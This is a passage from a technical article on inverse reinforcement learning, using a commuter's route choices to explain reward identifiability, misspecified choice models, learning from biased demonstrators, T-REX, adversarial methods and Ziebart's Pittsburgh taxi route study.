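Preferring the simpler explanation also can't determine the sign of the reward. Suppose we reverse both weights of the driver who dislikes turns, so that the driver enjoys long trips with many turns, and also reverse the choice rule, so that better options become exponentially less likely. The shares don't change, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. Observing the driver on other maps can't distinguish the two explanations, because the reversals cancel on every map. Asking the driver isn't enough on its own, since an answer is another action, and a driver with a reversed planner would say the opposite of what they want.

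The reversal argument is convincing as long as the programming language can express a minus sign in little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence comes from the details of human bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable planner would have to reproduce such differences. The conjecture is plausible, but the reversal alone shows that we need another assumption. The maximum-entropy model has one built in, because it fixes the planner before using any data.

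### How wrong the choice model may be

No fixed planner describes people exactly, so the practical question is how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer with unlimited data who assumes one choice model while the person follows another. They asked whether the inferred reward still has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order:

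| Model the observer assumes | Best policies remain correct if | Full ranking remains correct if |
|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses optimally | The model is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the model is right |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | In every state, the person takes each action sometimes and the best one most often | Only the amount of randomness is wrong |
| The person maximises causal entropy | A condition with no simple description holds | Only the amount of randomness is wrong |

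For a single choice among three routes, the Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy models are the same. The result therefore supports the conclusion that route A is best, which is true on average for all four drivers in the first table. It doesn't support the 39-second figure, because comparing minutes with turns requires the full ranking.

None of the three models is robust to an error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Even if the error is small, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be similar to the true one, as Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They had presumed in the 2022 paper that it would be. The 2024 paper measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. However small the error, they could not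 guarantee a difference below 0.5, which they consider very large.

The level crossing shows how this can happen. Suppose a driver's reward includes 1,000 for finding the gates open and −1,000 for finding them closed. If the gates are open exactly half the time, the two cancel on average. If they are open 51% of the time, the crossing is worth an extra 20 units. An observer who misjudges the probability of open gates by one percentage point would therefore misjudge the value of the crossing by the equivalent of about an hour of driving, at 0.322 units per minute.

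The theorems allow strange rewards like this because they cover every possible reward. The problem is much milder if the reward depends only on travel time. Suppose the crossing and the bypass keep their original travel times, and the gates are open 55% of the time but the observer assumes 50%. The inferred penalty is then 0.279 per minute instead of 0.322, an error of 13%.

The 2024 paper also shows that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward. This is easiest to see when a driver hardly cares about the outcome. With a penalty of 0.001 per minute and no penalty for turns, a driver takes A on 33.4% of trips. With a reward of 0.001 per minute instead, a driver takes A on 33.3%. These drivers have opposite preferences, but a very small error in the shares or the choice model could make one look like the other. A 50/40/10 split is much more reliable evidence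 that a driver dislikes long trips.

Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult. That seems right if we allow every possible reward. They also note that restricting the rewards may remove some of the negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed. A model with only minutes and turns gets much of its stability from such a restriction, but it excludes the true reward of the driver who likes the river.

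### Adding assumptions and asking questions

One response is to model the error explicitly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, including hyperbolic discounting, a pull towards immediate rewards that can make people abandon their plans. The same approach works for a false belief about route B. We make B's believed duration a third unknown and add the trip on which two equally long routes differ by two turns. If the driver splits those trips evenly, turns don't matter to the driver, and the original shares then give a believed duration of 20.7 minutes for B.

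That calculation works because we assumed that the error concerns only B. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they express a view about what counts as approximately rational behaviour and cannot come from observation alone. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions. They propose looking for a minimal set that a computer could use.

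We could also collect different data. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that learn from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. We could ask the driver to choose between 21 minutes with two turns and 22 minutes with none. We would state the times in the question, so a false belief about route B shouldn't affect the answer. The misinformed driver would usually choose 21 minutes, while the driver who dislikes turns would choose 22 slightly more often than 21. A commenter on *Data for IRL* expects comparisons to work better than demonstrations for learning human values.

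Comparisons don't remove the problem of beliefs altogether. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which concerns training AI systems on human feedback, cites work by Gong and Zhang, who assume that people have false beliefs about how the world works even while stating preferences. Their method infers those beliefs together with the reward. The paper also cites psychological research by Lichtenstein and Slovic on how people may form a preference while being asked about it. If the driver did this, their answer about 21 and 22 minutes may reveal little about what they wanted beforehand.

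Some errors disappear with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They consider two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. The second approaches Boltzmann-rational behaviour over time. For each kind, they either prove guarantees for particular inference methods or show that no guarantee is possible. A newcomer who keeps trying all three routes might be one of these kinds of learner. A driver who never tries a shortcut because he wrongly believes it is slow is not a no-regret learner, because the time he loses on each trip never shrinks.

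## Experiments with simulated demonstrators whose reward is known

We can't check the figure of 39 seconds per turn, because nobody has an independent measurement of how much the driver dislikes turning. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the reward, programs a demonstrator to act on it, and gives the learner only the resulting behaviour. Anyone can then compare the inferred reward with the original.

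*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why experiments with people can't replace these simulations. Researchers could ask volunteers what they wanted, but they would have to interpret the answers, and a wrong assumption about how people err would distort that interpretation too. Researchers also can't choose which errors a volunteer makes, and people make a mixture of them, including some that psychologists have yet to discover.

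A simulated demonstrator makes only the kinds of errors that someone programmed, so a method that handles all of them in the experiment may still fail on a person who makes a different kind.

### Errors that carry information

Chan and colleagues built their demonstrators by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. They studied eight errors, including these five:

| Error | Change to the equation | Effect on a driver |
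|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | A softened average replaces the maximum over actions | Usually takes the best road, and makes cheap mistakes more often than costly ones |
| Optimism | Good outcomes get too much probability | Expects the level crossing to be open |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes get too much probability | Ignores the risk of a rare delay |
| Short planning horizon | Planning stops after a few steps | Takes the road that starts well |
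| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than gains | Gives up a likely gain to avoid a small risk |

The first test used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions. The reward consisted of three numbers, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidates. The demonstrator took 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner had an exact model of the demonstrator's errors and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate. The score was the log-loss of the probability that the learner assigned to the true reward, so lower scores are better. A learner that assigns equal probability to all 64 candidates scores 4.16.

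With enough data, every error except loss aversion, seven of the eight, had at least one setting at which the learner did better than with an optimal demonstrator. At 30 steps, the most informative demonstrator was an optimist. This comparison favours the errors because it uses the best setting for each. Many other settings, particularly the extreme ones, made inference worse.

Noise helps for the same reason as in the example of the driver who always takes route A. Chan and colleagues prove this for a choice between an action with reward $\theta$, a positive whole number, and an action with reward 0. An optimal demonstrator always takes the first action, whatever $\theta$ is. With a standard amount of Boltzmann noise, the demonstrator takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 73% for $\theta = 1$, 88% for $\theta = 2$ and 95% for $\theta = 3$, so the learner can infer the reward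 from how often the demonstrator takes the first action. The proof assumes that the learner knows these probabilities exactly. In practice, the learner needs a lot of data to distinguish $\theta = 5$ from $\theta = 6$, because the probabilities are 99.3% and 99.8%.

A demonstrator's systematic errors can provide information about its reward even when its behaviour involves no randomness. In a 5-by-5 grid with two rewards and some holes in the ice, the optimal demonstrator always makes a detour to the larger reward, so its route is the same whether the smaller reward is 1 or 0. A demonstrator that plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is 1 but not if it is 0, so its route shows which value the smaller reward has.

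Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with continuous positions and speeds. A car has to merge between two slower cars, and the four candidate rewards differ only in how much the driver cares about keeping up speed:

| Steps planned ahead | Log-loss (1.386 means no information) | Similarity of inferred and true weights (at most 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
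| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged under all four rewards, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward it had. With three or five steps, drivers whose reward put enough weight on speed left the road to overtake, while the others merged. A log-loss of 0.690 is about $\log 2$, the loss expected if the learner had narrowed the four candidate rewards to two equally likely ones.

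The driving results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The learner was given the exact planning horizon. The similarity scores come from a separate fitting method that Chan and colleagues started at the true weights, so 0.999 means that the search stayed near those weights, and a search started elsewhere might not have found them. The simulation also advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so even the driver with the longest horizon apparently plans less than a second ahead.

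### The cost of assuming the wrong error

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume that the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, whatever error the demonstrator actually made. This harmed inference much more than any difference between the errors themselves did, and the result could be worse than keeping the uniform prior. Skalse and Abate's results on misspecified models are the theoretical counterpart to these experiments.

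A driver who expects the gates at the level crossing to be open always takes the crossing road, although it is slower on average than the bypass. If the learner assumes that he knows the true odds of the gates being closed, and travel time is the only feature, it has to infer that he prefers longer drives. The 2008 formula, which treats the gates as open, would describe this driver better than the causal model does.

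The learner's model of the error does not have to be perfect. In many cases, assuming the right kind of error but the wrong strength gave much better inference than using the Boltzmann model. Inference was also better than with the Boltzmann model when the learner assumed a different form of short-sightedness from the demonstrator's.

Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This seems optimistic, because people would have to be short-sighted in roughly the way the robot's model assumes, and the results couldn't be checked against a person's true reward, which nobody knows.

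### Learning the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the demonstrator's errors instead of assuming them. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Its layers imitate sweeps of the Bellman equation. Gradient steps can adjust the network to fit behaviour under known rewards, or adjust the rewards while the network is held fixed.

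Armstrong and Mindermann showed that learning the planner and the reward together requires a further assumption. Shah and colleagues tried two such assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and it learned the planner from these before inferring the rewards of 1,000 other tasks. In the other version, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They trained a network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

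The tests used 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. There were six demonstrators: one optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident and two that discounted the future hyperbolically. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The score was the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward. Averaging the published scores over each group of six gives:

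| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, trained on optimal behaviour | 87 | 47 |
| Neural planner, trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 75 | 85 |
| Neural planner, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Neural planner, learned without known rewards | 87 | 86 |
| Exact soft Bellman planner | 96 | 48 |

Learning the errors made the inference more reliable across demonstrators, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural one outweighed this benefit. They compared the planners on the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner earned 98.1% and the learned ones about 87%. An exact planner helps when its fixed model of choice fits the demonstrator, but the conclusion does not extend to the noisy demonstrators, on which the exact planner did much worse than both learned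 ones.

The same experiments allow a direct comparison between predicting behaviour and recovering preferences. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards, and measured how often each fitted model predicted the demonstrator's next action. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Model | Actions predicted correctly | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and reward learned together from a random start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
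| Planner and reward learned together from a near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact soft Bellman planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The model that predicted actions most accurately learned the worst reward, and the least accurate one learned the best. The exact planner's low accuracy may be partly harmless, because a square often has several equally good actions and the model may favour a different one from the demonstrator. Such ties don't explain why the model that started at random earned 2.6% for every one of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that its reward contained no information about what any of them wanted. Its planner network had apparently accounted for the behaviour by itself, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores the reward.

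Chan and colleagues warn that inference with a wrong model can be worse than no inference, which seems to conflict with the 80% that the Boltzmann assumption earned here on average. Much of the difference probably comes from how the results were scored. Log-loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A learner that gives the true reward a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9, while one that has learned nothing scores 4.16. Earning reward in these grids mostly requires finding the best square and staying there, and Shah and colleagues suggest that even a biased demonstrator reveals that square if it eventually gets there. For a trade-off such as 39 seconds per turn, log-loss is more relevant, because the best square on one map doesn't determine how the demonstrator would trade one thing for another.

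A record may also be uninformative because it ends too soon. *Data for IRL*, a project from the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative's summer research programme, describes part of a journey that is consistent with a reward in any of six states. Even with a correct model of the demonstrator's errors, we cannot tell which of the six it is. Chan and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of irrational demonstrators grew with the length of the record.

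The project also ran the original and causal maximum-entropy methods on demonstrators with false beliefs. The inferred reward was wrong, which agrees with Chan and colleagues' results because the learner had no information about the false beliefs. The published summary reports these failures without figures, so it gives no basis for estimating their size.

### Ranking poor demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, wanted a learner that could do better than its demonstrator. They argue that maximum-entropy methods tolerate occasional mistakes but still look for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, which ties the learner's performance to the demonstrator's. Their method, T-REX, uses a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It fits a neural reward $R$ so that the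 higher-ranked trajectory in each pair tends to have the higher total:

$$P(\tau_j \text{ ranks above } \tau_i) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_j)}{\exp R(\tau_i) + \exp R(\tau_j)}$$

This is the exponential formula for a choice between two routes, except that the person ranking the trips now makes the choice. It doesn't matter why the driver drove badly, as long as the ranking is mostly right. Any ranked pair is also evidence against the zero reward.

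Rankings can still leave the reward ambiguous. If someone has driven only route B (22 minutes, no turns) and route C (25 minutes, two turns) and ranks B higher, they may dislike longer drives, turns or both. Route A, which takes 20 minutes and has two turns, is better than B and C if only time matters, but no better than C if only turns matter. T-REX needs demonstrations that vary in enough ways to tell such explanations apart.

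Brown and colleagues tested the method on eight Atari video games, using 12 demonstrations per game from a program at different stages of its training. They ranked the demonstrations by their true scores but hid the score display from the reward network. A second program then learned to play by maximising the inferred reward. In its best of three training runs, it beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, scoring 221 against 32 in Breakout. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235.

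A program can score highly even when the inferred reward is wrong. The largest improvement was in Q\*bert, from 800 to 32,346, although the inferred reward matched the true score poorly. The program had found a way to lure an enemy off the edge repeatedly, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the inferred reward favoured long games without a decisive result. The program still scored −2, better than the best demonstration's −6, although both lost.

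The method also worked with less reliable rankings. Paid workers who compared videos of the demonstrations labelled only 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In three simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by when they occurred during the demonstrator's training, assuming that later ones were better. The results were mostly comparable to those with true rankings. This is a practical case of learning from a demonstrator that is still learning, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues study in theory.

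T-REX and Chan and colleagues' method both learn from poor behaviour, but Chan and colleagues' learner needs a model of the demonstrator's errors, while T-REX needs someone who can recognise a better result. That person's false beliefs can still distort the inferred reward. For example, if the driver who underestimates route B ranked trips by how long he thinks they took, the inferred reward would reflect his mistake.

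### A neural reward on the same grid

The grids in these experiments have at most a few hundred cells, so a computer can sweep them quickly. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the sweeps but replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network $r_\theta(s)$. The gradient still compares demonstrated counts with expected ones, and the chain rule passes the difference on to the network's parameters:

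$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\, \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrator visits state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is how often the model expects it to.

One of their benchmarks, Binaryworld, is a grid of red and blue cells. The reward is positive where exactly four of the nine cells in the surrounding 3-by-3 block are blue, negative where exactly five are, and zero elsewhere. A weighted sum of the nine colours can't represent this reward, because no single cell has a fixed effect on it. Although 30% of the demonstrated actions were random, the neural network reconstructed the reward accurately, while the original linear method did not. A method based on Gaussian processes, which assume that similar features have similar rewards, needed more demonstrations to cover the 512 possible colour patterns.

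The network makes the reward more flexible, but the likelihood is no longer concave in the network's parameters, so gradient ascent may reach different rewards from different starting points. The network also needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian-process method on simpler rewards. The method still sweeps a grid, so the curse of dimensionality remains. The other benchmark has only 32 by 32 cells.

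### Samples instead of sweeps

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the partition function from sampled trajectories. A learned policy generates the samples, and each sample counts in inverse proportion to its probability $q(\tau)$ under that policy:

$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}$$

If the policy already splits the driver's trips 50/40/10 among routes A, B and C, every term of this sum equals $Z$, so a single sample gives the exact answer. If the policy takes C on only 1% of trips, a sample of 50 has a 60% chance of missing C, and when it does, the estimate is about 9% too low on average. The algorithm therefore keeps improving the policy as the reward changes, without solving the whole planning problem after each update.

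Guided cost learning does not compute exact feature counts, and its estimate depends on whether the policy explores the relevant trajectories. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that matching behaviour over the whole task still scales poorly and requires simplifications, such as treating the dynamics as locally linear. Brown and colleagues list guided cost learning among the methods that do not scale to Atari games.

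Adversarial methods replace the estimate of $Z$ with a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. The learner's policy is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. If the driver splits trips 50/40/10 between A, B and C and the learner splits them evenly, an ideal discriminator gives odds of 1.5 to 1 that a trip by A came from the driver, 1.2 to 1 for B and 0.3 to 1 for C. Using the logarithms of these odds as rewards pushes the learner towards A and B. Once the learner matches the driver, all the odds are even and the reward is zero everywhere, so it is useless for a new trip. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) therefore keeps the policy as its result rather than the reward.

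Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018), is designed to keep a usable reward. It builds the learner's own probabilities into the discriminator, so a separate function $f$ must account for the demonstrator's probabilities. For the three routes, $f$ becomes the logarithm of the driver's shares, which puts A above B by 0.22 and above C by 1.61, exactly as in the maximum-entropy model. On a road network or a robot task, AIRL needs further restrictions to separate the reward of a step from the value of what follows.

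In practice, AIRL can be hard to train. Xu and colleagues compared it with GAIL, with a more recent method called f-IRL and with their own method on tasks of increasing size. Without noise in the demonstrations, the learners earned these shares of the demonstrator's score under the true reward:

| Task (numbers describing the state) | GAIL | AIRL | f-IRL | Receding horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
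| Lunar lander (8) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Hopping robot (11) | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Walking robot (17) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot (111) | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Car racing (96-by-96-pixel images) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

Scores for a rival method deserve some caution, even though Xu and colleagues tuned each method's settings for each task. AIRL's scores of 0.01 and 0.00 on the hopping and walking robots look like training failures, since GAIL learned something from the same demonstrations.

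### Matching a short stretch at a time

Xu and colleagues' receding-horizon method plans over short stretches of the task instead of the whole. At each step, it samples many short control sequences, simulates where they lead, and gives each one a weight that falls exponentially with its cost. It then compares the weighted result with the next few steps of the demonstrations, adjusts the cost function, moves forward one step and repeats. The method needs no table of the full state space because its computation concentrates on the states the learner passes through. However, it needs a simulator that can restart from any of those states, and it finds only a locally good plan.

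The length of the stretch matters a great deal. On the hopping robot, whose task lasts 1,000 steps, the learner improved quickly when it looked 5 steps ahead, but its final score was only about 1,100. With 20 steps it scored 3,072, close to the demonstrator's 3,222. With 100 steps it scored 3,083 but needed about ten times as much simulated practice.

The method also did well when the experimenters added noise to the demonstrator's controls. At the highest noise level, it earned 96% of the demonstrator's score on the hopping robot, compared with 43% for f-IRL. But the added noise was Gaussian, which is also how the method models human error in the controls. A demonstrator with a false belief or a short planning horizon would not fit this model, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice sacrifices some realism.

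One experiment tested whether a reward learned without noise could be used for planning in a noisy simulation. At the highest noise level, the new policy for the walking robot earned 69% of the demonstrator's original score. The demonstrator earned only 72% under the same noise, so the reward carried over well. It carried over less well for the hopping robot, where the new policy earned 67% and the demonstrator 90%.

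Transferring a reward to a different planner may be harder. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead matches a far-sighted demonstrator only if the costs of those 20 steps already reflect what comes later. In the commuter example, a planner that looks one street ahead takes the motorway only if the ramp itself has a high reward. With that reward, a planner that considers the whole trip could make a detour just to use the ramp. Xu and colleagues note that local optimisation may tie the learned cost to the optimiser, and they leave the question for later work.

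Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, combine a short-horizon planner with an adversarial discriminator. They also learn a value function for outcomes beyond the planner's horizon, so in principle the reward no longer has to include them. In a simulated navigation task, a car had to reach a goal about 14 metres from its starting area, and the learner had only four demonstrations. Although the planner looked at most 3 metres ahead, the method reached the goal from many starting points in a 40-by-40-metre area that the demonstrations hardly covered, where GAIL's policy often failed. It also needed less than half as much practice as GAIL to learn the original task. AIRL did not converge, which Han and colleagues attribute to instability in its form of reward.

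The navigation demonstrator had learned from a reward for being close to the goal, but it sometimes circled the goal instead of stopping. Han and colleagues chose the circling demonstrations because they are harder to imitate. Success on this task means reproducing the demonstrator's error as well as reaching the goal, so a faithful imitation would not show that the learner had recovered the original reward.

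These results are newer than Xu and colleagues', but the two sets can't be combined into a single ranking. Han and colleagues compared their method with GAIL and AIRL on the navigation task and on balancing a pole on a cart, and neither task appears in the earlier comparison. On the pole task, where their planner had to learn its own model of the dynamics, their method had no clear advantage and probably needed more exploration.

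They also tested a small real car, using one recorded demonstration and training in simulation. The demonstrator's reward was unknown, so they measured the average distance from the demonstrated path. GAIL's policy was off by 0.56 metres. A planner using the reward that GAIL had learned was off by 0.37 metres after some tuning by hand, so that reward contained useful information that GAIL's own policy had not used. Han and colleagues' method, which trains the reward and the planner together, reduced the error to 0.17 metres. This may be partly because the reward suits that particular planner, and the experiment did not test the reward with a different planner.

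## Records of taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The true reward behind real driving is unknown, so a study has to judge an inferred reward by how well it predicts trips not used in the fitting. Ziebart and colleagues did this in 2008 with GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours, at all times of day. They were doing their ordinary work, and the researchers assigned no routes. As far as the researchers knew, no earlier study of inverse reinforcement learning had used so much demonstration data, although Barnes and colleagues have since worked with a worldwide road graph.

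### From GPS readings to trips

The GPS devices logged a position every 6 to 10 seconds while a cab was moving. Because the readings were noisy, Ziebart and colleagues matched them to roads with a particle filter, which simulates many vehicles on the road network and concentrates on those that best fit the readings. They then split each trace wherever the cab had barely moved for some time, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short (fewer than ten road segments), too cyclic or too noisy. They used 20% of the remaining trips, about 1,850, to fit the weights and the other 7,403 for testing.

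This cleaning can affect the inferred preferences. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues' companion paper on the same drivers, notes that a taxi may stop only long enough to let a passenger out, which is hard to distinguish from a long red light. If the software misses such a stop, two direct trips become one trip with a detour, and the model has to treat the detour as a mistake or as a preference for the roads along it. Discarding cyclic trips probably removes the worst of these errors, but it also removes trips on which a driver really did go in circles, so the drivers may look more efficient than they were.

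Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features to describe each route through the Pittsburgh road graph, which has 300,000 segments. The features measure the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed class and on roads with each number of lanes, and how many times the driver goes straight or turns left, right, hard left or hard right. They exclude traffic, the time of day and whether a passenger was on board. The researchers fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers.

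### How well the weights predicted routes

For each held-out trip, the model received the start and the destination and had to predict the route between them. Ziebart and colleagues compared it with maximum margin planning, with the junction-by-junction model and with a planner that chose the fastest route according to each road's speed:

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
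|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Junction-by-junction, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Junction-by-junction, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model closely matched about 730 more trips than the fastest-route planner, but only about 165 more than the best rival, which used the same features. That rival achieved 77% of the maximum-entropy model's gain over the planner in close matches and 84% of its gain in matched distance. Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning weights on road features, and the whole-route formula adds a little more. The maximum-entropy model still failed to match 47% of the trips closely.

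Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level. However, they split the data into training and test sets by trip rather than by driver, so the results show how well the weights predict more trips by the same 25 drivers, but not how well they would predict a new driver's trips.

The difference in log probability looks larger. The maximum-entropy model gave a typical recorded route a probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the junction-by-junction model. Only this column tests the predicted distribution, since the other two depend on a single predicted route per trip. The paper's text and table caption are inconsistent about whether the figures come from training trips or held-out trips. With only 22 features and about 1,850 training trips, overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but results from training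 trips would be weaker evidence of predictive ability.

### The routes left out of the comparison

The maximum-entropy formula covers every possible route, but Ziebart and colleagues considered only a smaller, fixed class of "reasonably good paths" when maximising the probability of each trip. This restriction limited the number of routes with loops and made the algorithm significantly faster, although it takes polynomial time either way. The optimisation problem remained convex.

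Routes a driver never takes are also evidence of preferences, so leaving them out can change the fitted weights. For the driver who splits trips 50/40/10 among routes A, B and C, a turn was as bad as 39 seconds of travel time. Suppose there is also a fourth route, with six turns and a time of 22 minutes, which the driver never uses. If we include it and fit the weights again to the same recorded trips, a turn becomes as bad as 65 seconds, because the weights must now give a low probability to a route with so many turns.

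The inferred trade-off therefore depends partly on which routes count as reasonably good, and judging this requires some measure of cost before the fitting starts. Ziebart and colleagues do not explain how they chose these routes. Their results support the claim that the model compared the recorded trips with plausible alternatives, but not the stronger claim that it compared them with all routes.

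The shortcut also complicates the comparison of log probabilities, because leaving routes out of the partition function raises the probability of every route that remains. If the omitted routes would have received about 65% of the probability, their omission could by itself explain the gap between −7.91 and −6.85, unless the junction-by-junction model had the same restriction. The matching scores are less affected because finding the lowest-cost route does not require the partition function, although the weights still depend on which routes are included.

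### What the costs mean in seconds

To make the weights easier to interpret, Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds of interstate driving at 65 miles an hour. A mile at that speed takes 55 seconds. If the weight for a left turn converted to 20 seconds, the model would predict that drivers are equally willing to make the turn or to drive about a third of a mile further on the interstate.

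These costs in seconds combine driving time with drivers' preferences, because travel time is not one of the 22 features. The cost of a left turn includes both the wait for oncoming traffic and any dislike of turning, and the cost of a small road includes the time taken to drive it. At 25 miles an hour, a mile takes 144 seconds, so if a mile of local road had a total cost of 200 seconds, only 56 would reflect something other than driving time.

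The features also overlap. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* gives an example with 3.3 miles of highway, 2.0 of major streets and 0.3 of local streets. The same 5.6 miles are counted again by speed class and by number of lanes. If we add 10 seconds a mile to the cost of every road type and subtract 10 from every speed class, no route's cost changes. We can therefore infer from the records how much worse one road is than another, but not how much of a mile's cost comes from its type and how much from its speed. That split depends on the fitting procedure.

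The model also adds a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which helps discourage routes made up of many short roads. On a trip of 300 segments, this adds 7 minutes. If a mapmaker divided every segment in two, the total penalty at the same weight would be 14 minutes, even though the streets hadn't changed. Road graphs avoid a grid, but the inferred reward still depends on how the map divides the roads into states.

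### Adding traffic and the time of day

Ziebart and colleagues call the version of the model in their companion paper PROCAB, short for Probabilistically Reasoning from Observed Context-Aware Behavior. They first asked the taxi drivers to rate what influenced their routes, from 1 (no influence) to 5 (strong influence). Accidents had the highest average, 4.50, followed by construction at 4.42. The time of day and sporting events both averaged about 4.3, and weather was lowest at 3.62. The researchers then added reports of accidents, congestion and closures, collected every 15 minutes, and let the weights vary with the time of day and between weekdays and weekends. They also gave every road segment its own feature to account for anything they had not measured, and penalised large weights to limit overfitting.

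One test was to predict the driver's next turn, given the destination, at 55,725 junctions with more than one option. Random guessing was right 46.4% of the time. The best Markov model, which predicts a turn from how often drivers made it after the same recent road segments, reached 86.2%. PROCAB reached 91.0% without the traffic and time features and 93.2% with them, at which point it made about half as many errors as the Markov model.

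Another Markov model represented the destination as a cell on a map grid. With a single cell for the whole map, it was right 85.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 73.1% with 100 by 100 cells and to 59.3% with 4 million. Finer discretisation reduced accuracy because fewer past trips ended in each cell. PROCAB can use the exact destination because it applies the same weights to trips to all destinations.

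PROCAB also predicted whole routes better than the original model, matching 82.6% of the distance and closely matching 61.0% of trips. The fastest-route planner scored almost the same as before, 72.5% and 44.0%, so the new test trips were probably about as hard to predict. But PROCAB trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new features. The separate feature for each segment may improve predictions without explaining them. A high cost for one street could reflect potholes, a speed trap or a false belief about delays, and that cost can't be used to predict routes in another city.

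To predict an unknown destination, PROCAB compares how much closer the driver has come to each candidate. Suppose the office and the airport start out equally likely, and travel time is the only factor, with a weight of 0.322 per minute. If the driver is now 4 minutes closer to the office and 2 minutes further from the airport, the odds in favour of the office are $e^{0.322 \times 6}$, or about 7 to 1. On 1,881 held-out trips, PROCAB's estimate was off by an average of 6.7 kilometres after a tenth of the trip and 3.3 kilometres after nine-tenths. Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers use their travel time efficiently, was off by 7.7 and 3.7 kilometres, and was slightly more accurate than PROCAB after 60% of the trip. Since a system that doesn't learn drivers' preferences can do nearly as well, success at this task is weak evidence that the preferences PROCAB infers are right.

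### One set of weights for many drivers

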